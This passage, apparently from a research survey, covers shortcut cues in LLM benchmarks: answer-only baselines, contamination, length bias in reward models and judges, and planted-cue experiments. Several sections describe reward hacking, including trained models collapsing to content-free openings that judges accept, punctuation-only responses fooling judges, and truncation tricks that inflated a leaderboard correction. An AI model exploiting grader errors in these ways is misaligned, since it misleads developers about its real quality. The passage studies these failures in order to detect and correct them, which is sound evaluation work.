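accuracy = k + (1 − k)·c

For MMLU-Pro this gives k = (0.41 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 34%, compared with 19% for MMLU. MMLU-Pro is the harder benchmark, but its answers are easier to guess without the question, probably because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of its wrong options. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Without the question, untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it got 87%.

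Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The higher scores with training measure how much a model could learn from a benchmark's options, and an ordinary model will not have learned all of it.

### Questions about an image that the model cannot see

Benchmarks that combine text with images allow more versions of the test. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares the answers models give when they receive both the image and the question, the image alone, the question alone, or only the answer options.

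*MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 all kept more than half of their accuracy without the images on every benchmark tested. However, the ratio is not corrected for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that scored 45% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 0.56.

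Models can also answer many medical image questions without seeing the image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 configurations of open-weight models on six sets of these questions. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the images and 29.7% with only the answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required the image. Without the images, models still scored well above the chance level of 20%.

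Interpreting other results requires a careful choice of baseline. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3% on questions about chest X-rays, and three models that saw the X-rays scored between 58.2% and 68.8%. Most of the questions asked whether a particular finding was present. The text-only model got 57.5% of those right, but always answering "no" would have scored 52%, so the model was using only a weak cue.

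Text can also be legitimate evidence, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely than others, and a doctor would use them too. Images still help on some benchmarks. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online consultations in China, adding the images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, from text-only scores of 23 to 35.

Some researchers have tried to build benchmarks without these cues. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, models that had to write an answer without seeing the scan were right only 2% to 10% of the time, compared with 11.5% to 33% on two older sets. Wang and colleagues assembled 1,000 items on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%, well below what guessing would give on questions with four or five options. Either the models often declined to answer, or the wording now points towards wrong options.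 Gururangan and colleagues had warned of the second possibility, since removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a cue for the other two labels.

### Do models use the cues when they have the whole question?

Success on a partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it when given the full input. Similarly, a student who has to answer without the question will use any clue in the options, but may simply read the question when it is provided. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this distinction in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

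Researchers can test how a model uses the full input by keeping the cue and changing the rest so that the correct answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with 300 SNLI pairs that simpler models had labelled correctly, often from the hypothesis alone. In one pair, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, while the premise placed her in a green field. They changed the field to the Sahara, which turned the contradiction into an entailment. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had trained on full pairs, labelled 76% to 90% of the edited pairs correctly for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. The claim in the paper's title that NLI models can ignore context, "but they don't", is therefore a little too strong, though RoBERTa clearly used the premise most of the time.

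Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a similar test for multiple choice. They searched existing benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had opposite answers. A model that ignores the question and always prefers the same option gets exactly one of each pair right. On 820 such questions, 12 models ranked almost as they had on the original benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers concluded that no model owed its rank to the options alone. That conclusion is fair for ranks, but the original scores could still be too high, because the order would also stay the same if all 12 models relied on the options to a similar degree.

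A method that takes less work is to swap in part of another item. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with a random one, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label. A model that keeps its old label has probably ignored the premise. They found that how much models ignored the premise depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 ignored it more often as they added worked examples to the prompt, even though its accuracy on the normal test rose. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from cues in the examples.

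*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same kind of swap with images. A medical model trained without images scored 56% on 100 pathology questions with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones. With so few questions, the nine-point difference could be chance, but a model that depended on the images should have done much worse with the wrong ones. A version trained with images changed only about a third of its answers when the images were shuffled. Some answers should stay the same, since two images can have the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

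### Free answers in place of options

If the options give away the answer, one remedy is to remove them. Chandak and colleagues recommend showing the model only the question and having it write its own answer. A second language model then checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. This is easier than the job of an ordinary LLM judge, which has to work out for itself whether an answer is correct.

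They checked several grading methods against known results, using a measure of agreement called Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On hard maths problems, a very small model with the reference answer reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve unaided. This comparison favours free answers by design, since the known results were grades for free answers, but it does show that the two formats measure different things.

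On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the answer options lowered accuracy by more than 20% and changed the ranking of the 17 models. Without the options, models lose cues, but they also lose a way to check their work. Models often solve a problem first and then look for their result among the options, and if it isn't there, they try again. This helps them catch mistakes, but they still need the question to do it.

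The method only suits questions that have one correct answer and make sense without the options. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of the set. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get the grader to accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

### New problems in an old style

Removing the options doesn't solve the problem of contamination, because a model that has seen a test question with its answer may get it right in any format. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), training data may include the test itself, paraphrases that a search for matching text will miss, or other datasets derived from the test. Developers can search their own training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K and AIME problems, and looked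 for similar meanings as well as matching text. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, but they can write new problems and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on the original test.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems to compare with GSM8K. The writers used no language models and had to match the old problems in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

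The largest drop on the new problems was about eight points. Most of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them, whatever their size. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But phi-2 lost only about six points and still solved more than half of the new problems, so its much larger drop on *GSM-Symbolic* probably came mostly from something other than memorisation, such as poor arithmetic.

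A small drop in accuracy on fresh test items does not prove that a model's training data was free of the original ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have removed the test problems from the training data for that model alone. Mistral Large was probably trained on the same problems as the others but was capable enough to solve such problems without having trained on them.

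### Practising for the test

A model may also do well because its developers trained it on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". Unlike with contamination, the model need not have seen any of the test items, just as a student can practise on old exam papers without seeing this year's. The researchers regard such training as legitimate or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

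They tested 56 base models and fitted their accuracy A on each benchmark with

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was about half a point on both, too small to distinguish from zero.

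Changing the test format helped separate the effect of practice from that of memorised answers. In the usual test for ARC and HellaSwag, the model does not see a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer and older models differed by little more than a point on this test. When the researchers listed the same options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at lettered questions.

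The result for maths is harder to interpret because 600,000 examples can teach mathematics as well as the format of a test. Older models could catch up with a modest amount of training, but the result does not show how general the newer models' advantage was. Practice of this kind can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, but it is not strictly a shortcut, since it need not involve a cue that stops working.

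To see how the two comparisons fit together, suppose that models A and B take a public test, then a newly written test of equal difficulty, and then another new test after identical fine-tuning on practice questions.

| Test | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| New items | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| New items, after equal practice | 79% | 76% | 3 points |

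A's lead falls from 12 points to six when the items are new, so half of it came from memorised items. It falls to three after equal practice, because B had more to gain from getting used to the task. The remaining three points are the best estimate of A's advantage in general skill. With 1,000 questions in each test, chance could easily move a model's score by three points between two tests, so only the six-point effect would be reasonably secure. The calculation assumes that the new items do not share the old ones' cues.

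### New items from an old generator

That last assumption can fail when a program writes the new items. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that produces yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities and asks, for instance, whether a treatment would make an outcome more likely. The researchers generated 9,866 questions, and recent reasoning models regularly scored over 90%.

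But the program's questions follow patterns. A model can answer many questions about the average effect of a treatment just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A simple classifier trained on surface features of the questions scored 87%. Four open-weight models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 of its questions, all four scored above 80%. CLADDER questions have circulated widely online, so commercial models may have learned the patterns in the same way, even if they had never seen these particular questions.

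Clarke and colleagues also ran a partial-input test. When they removed the background conditions and the description of which variables affect which, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed one or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. These results are strong evidence that the questions contain usable cues, but weaker evidence that the models ignore the description when they have it. To show that, the researchers would have to alter the description so that the right answer changes, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with their premises.

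They also tried CounterBench, a similar benchmark from a different group, on which leading models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. They take this as a sign that the models had learned patterns specific to CLADDER. However, the simple classifier, trained only on CLADDER's surface features, scored 79% on CounterBench. At least some of those features therefore help predict answers on both benchmarks, and it is unclear why much stronger models did not benefit from them.

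## Statistical studies of length and style in reward models and judges

Language models grade each other's work as reward models and LLM judges. Nobody can write down a complete rule for a good answer to an open question, so these graders learn from examples of what people or other models preferred, and they can pick up cues that serve as shortcuts. Researchers have studied length more than any other cue. Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their quality warrants. It is harder to measure than position bias because a researcher can swap the order of two responses without changing either, but can rarely lengthen a response without changing its content.

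### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a single score, R(x, y), which it learns from recorded choices between pairs of responses. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂))

The probability that a response is chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives each response a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

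Preference data records which response won but not why. Suppose a reward model estimates a response's quality correctly but then adds 0.8 points per 100 words. Response A has a quality of 2 and is 100 words long, so it scores 2.8. Response B has a quality of 1 and is 300 words long, so it scores 3.4. The reward model gives B a 65% chance of being preferred, whereas on quality alone A would have had a 73% chance. If the better response was also the longer one in most of the training pairs, the reward model will do well on held-out pairs from the same source. It has still learned a shortcut in the classical sense, because it will fail on pairs like A and B.

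### Longer answers and higher rewards

Training a language model on a reward model's scores often makes its answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, the founding study of the subject, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from this training was due to length alone.

The researchers used three sets of preference data. WebGPT records people's choices between long answers to general questions, and Stack ranks answers to technical questions by the votes they received online. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one under instructions that made it worse. For each set, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to train a small Llama model.

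To separate length from everything else, they sorted the outputs from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. If the answers had improved in other ways, the reward should have risen within the bands too. They also repeated the training with a reward that ignored content altogether:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

This reward is highest when a response is exactly L tokens long, with L set between 120 and 250 depending on the data. In the table of results, win rates are against the model before this training, as judged by a panel of prompted OpenAI models.

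| Data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is only approximate because few bands contained outputs from both before and after training. When a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%, which is still small. Length could contribute less on Stack because answers there were already close to the maximum length.

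The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three sets. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may also have liked long answers, which could explain this result, but the judges did not simply pick whichever answer was longer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, whereas answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers. Training may still have improved the answers, but the results show that the learned reward models contributed little that a length target could not.

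The preference data alone does not explain such a strong effect. Always choosing the longer response would match the recorded preference only 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the pairs they learned easily tended to be ones where the longer response was preferred. When a reward model was confident but wrong, it had usually chosen the longer response.

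Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack it removed the correlation with length, and the language model's answers became shorter and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly fell, so something other than a simple imbalance in the data must have led the reward model to rely on length.

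### More words or more information?

Longer answers often deserve to win because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that this accounts for most of the apparent bias toward length. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions under different instructions and then judge the results against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But ordinary answers repeated three times, and long answers full of loosely related material, lost to the ordinary answers more often than they won. A judge that rewarded length itself should have preferred the repeated and padded answers.

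This is good evidence against the crudest form of length bias. But a judge that detects repetition may still reward a plausible sentence that adds nothing. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question, and text can be unpredictable without being useful. Their main experiments also measure GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from people's.

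People also seem to prefer longer answers. The developers of AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot benchmark, at first didn't control for length because they had found similar preferences in human judgments. The problem became clearer once the benchmark had a public leaderboard. A preference for longer answers does little harm when longer answers also have more content, but model developers competing for a high score have a reason to pad their models' answers.

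### Controlling for length on a leaderboard

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when they told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

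Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were the same length. If p is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response, they fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = model term + φ·tanh(d) + instruction term

The model term is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for tasks that suit one of the two better. The variable d is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The coefficient φ measures how much extra length helps. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted equation and recalculating gives the corrected win rate. For example, if the model term is −0.2, the length term is 0.48 and the instruction term is zero, the judge prefers the tested model 57% of the time, but the corrected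 figure is 45%.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was told to be concise or detailed. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several open models that had been through preference training fell eight. Dubois and colleagues think those open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

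The correction assumes that, apart from the instruction term, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If a model writes more when it knows more, the correction removes some real quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the correction needs both long and short answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether each model has given both.

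Developers could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left only some of its best ones whole. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

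### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from elaboration

Dubois and colleagues could estimate φ because they gave each model one overall strength and had hundreds of answers of different lengths from each. Ranking individual responses is harder. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that researchers can't solve this problem without further assumptions, however many comparisons they collect.

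Suppose response i has an unknown quality θ_i and a fixed, visible feature x_i, which is 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge's bias towards elaborate responses is c. Leaving aside the order of the responses, the log-odds that the judge prefers a to b are

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

Now choose any number δ, add δx_i to the quality of every response and subtract δ from the bias. The log-odds become

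(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

The δ terms cancel, so every comparison has the same predicted outcome as before. Suppose a terse response has a quality of 2, an elaborate one has a quality of 1, and the judge has a bias of 1.5 towards the elaborate one. The log-odds in favour of the terse response are 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. They would also be −0.5 if the elaborate response had a quality of 2.5 and the judge had no bias. The judge's verdicts would therefore look the same whether it tends to pick the worse response, as in the first case, or the better one, as in the second.

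Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They fixed c at different values and refitted everything else each time. The equation fit the verdicts equally well for every value, to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias does not have this problem, because the same response can appear first in one comparison and second in another.

Software for correcting judges still estimates c, but the estimate depends on a built-in assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The correction helps when this is roughly true but can do harm otherwise. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries did tend to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. Xu and colleagues suggest collecting a few trusted comparisons and using the corrected ranking only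 if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

A better remedy is to write the same content at two lengths. Both versions then have the same θ, which cancels when the judge compares them, so the log-odds in favour of the elaborate version equal c. If the judge picks the elaborate version 80% of the time, c is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. With pairs like these, the verdicts did contain evidence about c, and more pairs gave more evidence.

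This works only if the elaboration adds nothing of value, so Xu and colleagues added phrases that sounded authoritative but had no content. For an ordinary explanation or example, someone still has to decide whether it improves the answer, which can't be determined from the judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues note that the underlying mathematics was already familiar in psychometrics, the study of mental testing. Their contribution is to show that it undermines a common way of correcting LLM judges.

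### Bias in fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues used the same kind of empty elaboration to compare fifteen judges. They built sets of 30 answers to factual questions out of true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer, and elaborated some answers regardless of quality. Five answers in each set were fully correct, and they scored each judge by how many of those five its comparisons placed at the top. The usual correction was appropriate here because quality and elaboration were unrelated by design. The table shows eight of the judges.

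| Judge | Sets | Estimated bias towards elaboration | Top five found | Top five found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
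| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

Five cheap judges had a strong bias towards elaborate answers, and correcting for it helped all of them. Seven others, including the most capable, found all of the top five without correction. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as absent in frontier judges. The little evidence available suggests that this is right for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, but DeepSeek-V4-flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favoured elaborate answers. These two probably found the top five because they could tell true statements from false ones well enough to outweigh the bias. A bias of 0.5 would still make a judge choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers 62% of the time.

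Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content. It always chose the elaborate version over the simpler one, and an answer formatted with markdown (such as headings and bold type) over a plain one. But it marked answers down when the extra length was obvious filler, much as the judge in Hu and colleagues' study penalized answers pasted three times. The judges seem to respond to the appearance of substance, so a word count may miss much of the bias.

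### Newer reward models and wordy correct answers

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now choose their training data to prevent it. *One Bias After Another* tests whether this has worked, using maths problems from GSM8K, where a solution can be wordy and still correct. For each problem, a small Llama model produced a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct one, more than twice as long. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the result after the researchers removed the direction in the reward model's internal activations that best separated wordy solutions from concise ones.

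| Reward model | Concise and correct | Wordy and correct | Wordy and correct, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, is biased toward longer solutions. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of the same length, and did well only when the correct one was longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the correct solution higher 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% when it was wordy. A reward model that can identify the correct solution should not rank it below an incorrect one for being wordy. Lowering its score for wordiness is still reasonable, and some of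 the rewritten solutions may have been confusing as well as long.

On RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt, the newer models' scores still rose with response length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that may be because certain prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high scores. The same reward model can score longer answers higher on one kind of task and lower on another, so it is too simple to say that developers have fixed or reversed length bias.

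Features of style other than length also affect the scores. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the five reward models were on average 23 percentage points less likely to rank it above a wrong answer stated plainly. The reward models also tended to give higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

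### An error that another model learns to exploit

Relying on a cue can do more damage in a reward model than in a model that solves problems. A solver that relies on a cue makes mistakes on questions where the cue is misleading, so its mistakes are rare if those questions are rare. When a reward model overrates certain responses, training another model with its scores makes those responses more common.

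A standard formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Bias Substitution*, shows how large the effect can be. If training with a drift penalty of strength β runs to its ideal end point, then

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are empty but impressive, and that the reward model wrongly scores them one point above the rest, which all get the same score. With β at 0.2, training to the ideal end point multiplies the relative weight of the empty responses by exp(5), or about 148, and their share rises from 1% to 60%. A same-distribution test, which uses responses from the original model, would hardly show the fault because it affects only 1% of them. Training then shifts the distribution toward the responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Real training stops before the ideal end point, but it shifts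 the distribution in the same direction.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a language model with an LLM judge that compared each response with a reference answer. The judge kept marking the model's responses correct even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and become generic openings that introduced a solution without giving one.

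Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses with no content, some of them only punctuation, on a range of other judges. On one set of general questions, Llama3-70B accepted 66% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Larger judges were not reliably better, since the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%. Ordinary tests of a judge would probably miss this fault, because few people would submit an empty opening as an answer. The fault was fairly easy to correct. They took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong and added them to the training data. Judges trained this way accepted almost none of the ten responses, even though the added examples included none of them.

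A judge's errors about length can mislead training in the same way. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a model first exploits the error with the highest product of two rates: how often the judge makes it and how often the model already produces that kind of response. A judge's error rate alone therefore does not show which of its errors will matter.

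### Removing one bias and strengthening another

If a reward model has several biases, correcting one may lead the language model to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To test for it, they trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran the training four times at each setting.

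The penalty did shorten responses, from an average of 204 tokens in the runs without it to 170 in those with the largest penalty. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted less reliably whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered in free text, fell from 56% to 41%, while its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed the same in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

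Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the reward model, which gives lower scores to expressions of doubt. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" also take up tokens, so the length penalty and the reward model both discourage them. This explanation is plausible, but the rise was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter responses could have reduced accuracy directly, for instance by leaving less room to work towards an answer. The model also did not become significantly more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can have serious side effects that measuring length would not reveal. It is weaker evidence that the model replaced one bias with another, and it involved only one small model.

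Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can't rule out such side effects. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses, so the test scores are identical. The cases differ only in the language model at the start of training. After training, one model has improved, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has become worse because of a new bias, and the fourth has become worse because the correction went too far. Knowing the true quality of every test response would not distinguish the cases, because the test does not contain the responses that the trained models produce.

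They also retested a published correction for length bias and found that it worked less well than the usual measure suggested. Across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training depends on how a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, and in those rankings, all four newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

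According to Lamparth and colleagues, none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without side effects. Twelve found that the language model's responses had improved, but they did not track other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on at least two language models and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses. The test could involve either training the models briefly or having the reward model pick the best of several responses. It would still miss a shift to a feature that nobody had thought to measure.

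## Training experiments with a planted cue

Most of the studies so far tried to infer from a finished model's mistakes which rule it used, and the origin of the rule usually stayed uncertain. Position bias, for example, might come from uneven answer keys in the training data. In a planted-cue experiment, the researchers create the correlation themselves. They add a harmless feature to the training examples, pair it with one answer, and then test the model on items where the feature is missing or paired with a different answer.

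The design needs controls, because an added feature can also make an item harder to understand. A model that learned without the cue should take the altered test, and a model that learned with the cue should take an unaltered one. If accuracy falls only when both the examples and the test contain the cue, the model has learned to connect the cue with an answer. (Researchers also plant hints in single questions to see whether a model's written reasoning mentions them, but that is a test of the reasoning.)

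### A trigger word in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with their labels. The positive ones are "A warm, clever comedy" and "Superb acting throughout", and the negative ones are "Dull from start to finish" and "A waste of two hours". An experimenter adds "water" to the end of both positive reviews. The examples now fit two rules. One is to judge the sentiment, and the other is to answer "positive" whenever a review ends in "water". If the next review is "A tedious mess water", the first rule gives "negative" and the second gives "positive".

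Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this kind of test on six older models from the GPT-2 and OPT families. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." With the word as the cue, GPT2-large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably following the cue. The table gives the accuracy of the four OPT models on SST2, another set of film reviews.

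| Model | Ordinary prompt and test | Word cue, reversed in test | Sentence cue, reversed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 75.4% | 62.3% |

In the controls, putting the cue only in the prompt's examples changed accuracy by at most about six points, and putting it only in the test reviews changed it by less than four. The large drops therefore came from the link between cue and label. A single marked example among eight was enough to cause a large drop.

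Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such cues, but the evidence is mixed. OPT-13B had the largest drop in performance of the OPT models in six of eight comparisons across four datasets, but the three smaller models followed no consistent order. GPT2-base, the smallest model, did no better than guessing on the ordinary tests. The word cue lowered its accuracy by at most about two points, but the sentence cue cut it from 52% to about 10% on a set of product reviews, so even a very weak model could follow a cue. On a task of finding a director's name in a text, the drop with a word cue was 15.6 points for OPT-1.3B and 6.6 for OPT-13B, the opposite of the claimed trend.

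### Words, styles and topics in fine-tuning data

A word added to the end of a review is an artificial cue. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted subtler cues in fine-tuning data. Their "occurrence" cues were the word "honestly", a set of 15 phrases with the same meaning, and a sentence naming either a country or a city. For "style" cues, they had Llama2-70B rewrite texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. "Concept" cues were topics. For example, a model had to predict a beer's rating for mouthfeel from a text that also discussed its aroma.

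To plant a cue in Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, researchers added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. BERT's accuracy was 63% on a normal test, where the cue still helped, and 36% on a test with these proportions reversed.

The next table compares BERT with three Llama models. The first five rows are for short comments that express one of four emotional states, and the last two are for the beer reviews. Each cell gives the macro F1 score on the normal test and then on the reversed one. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 and weights every class equally.

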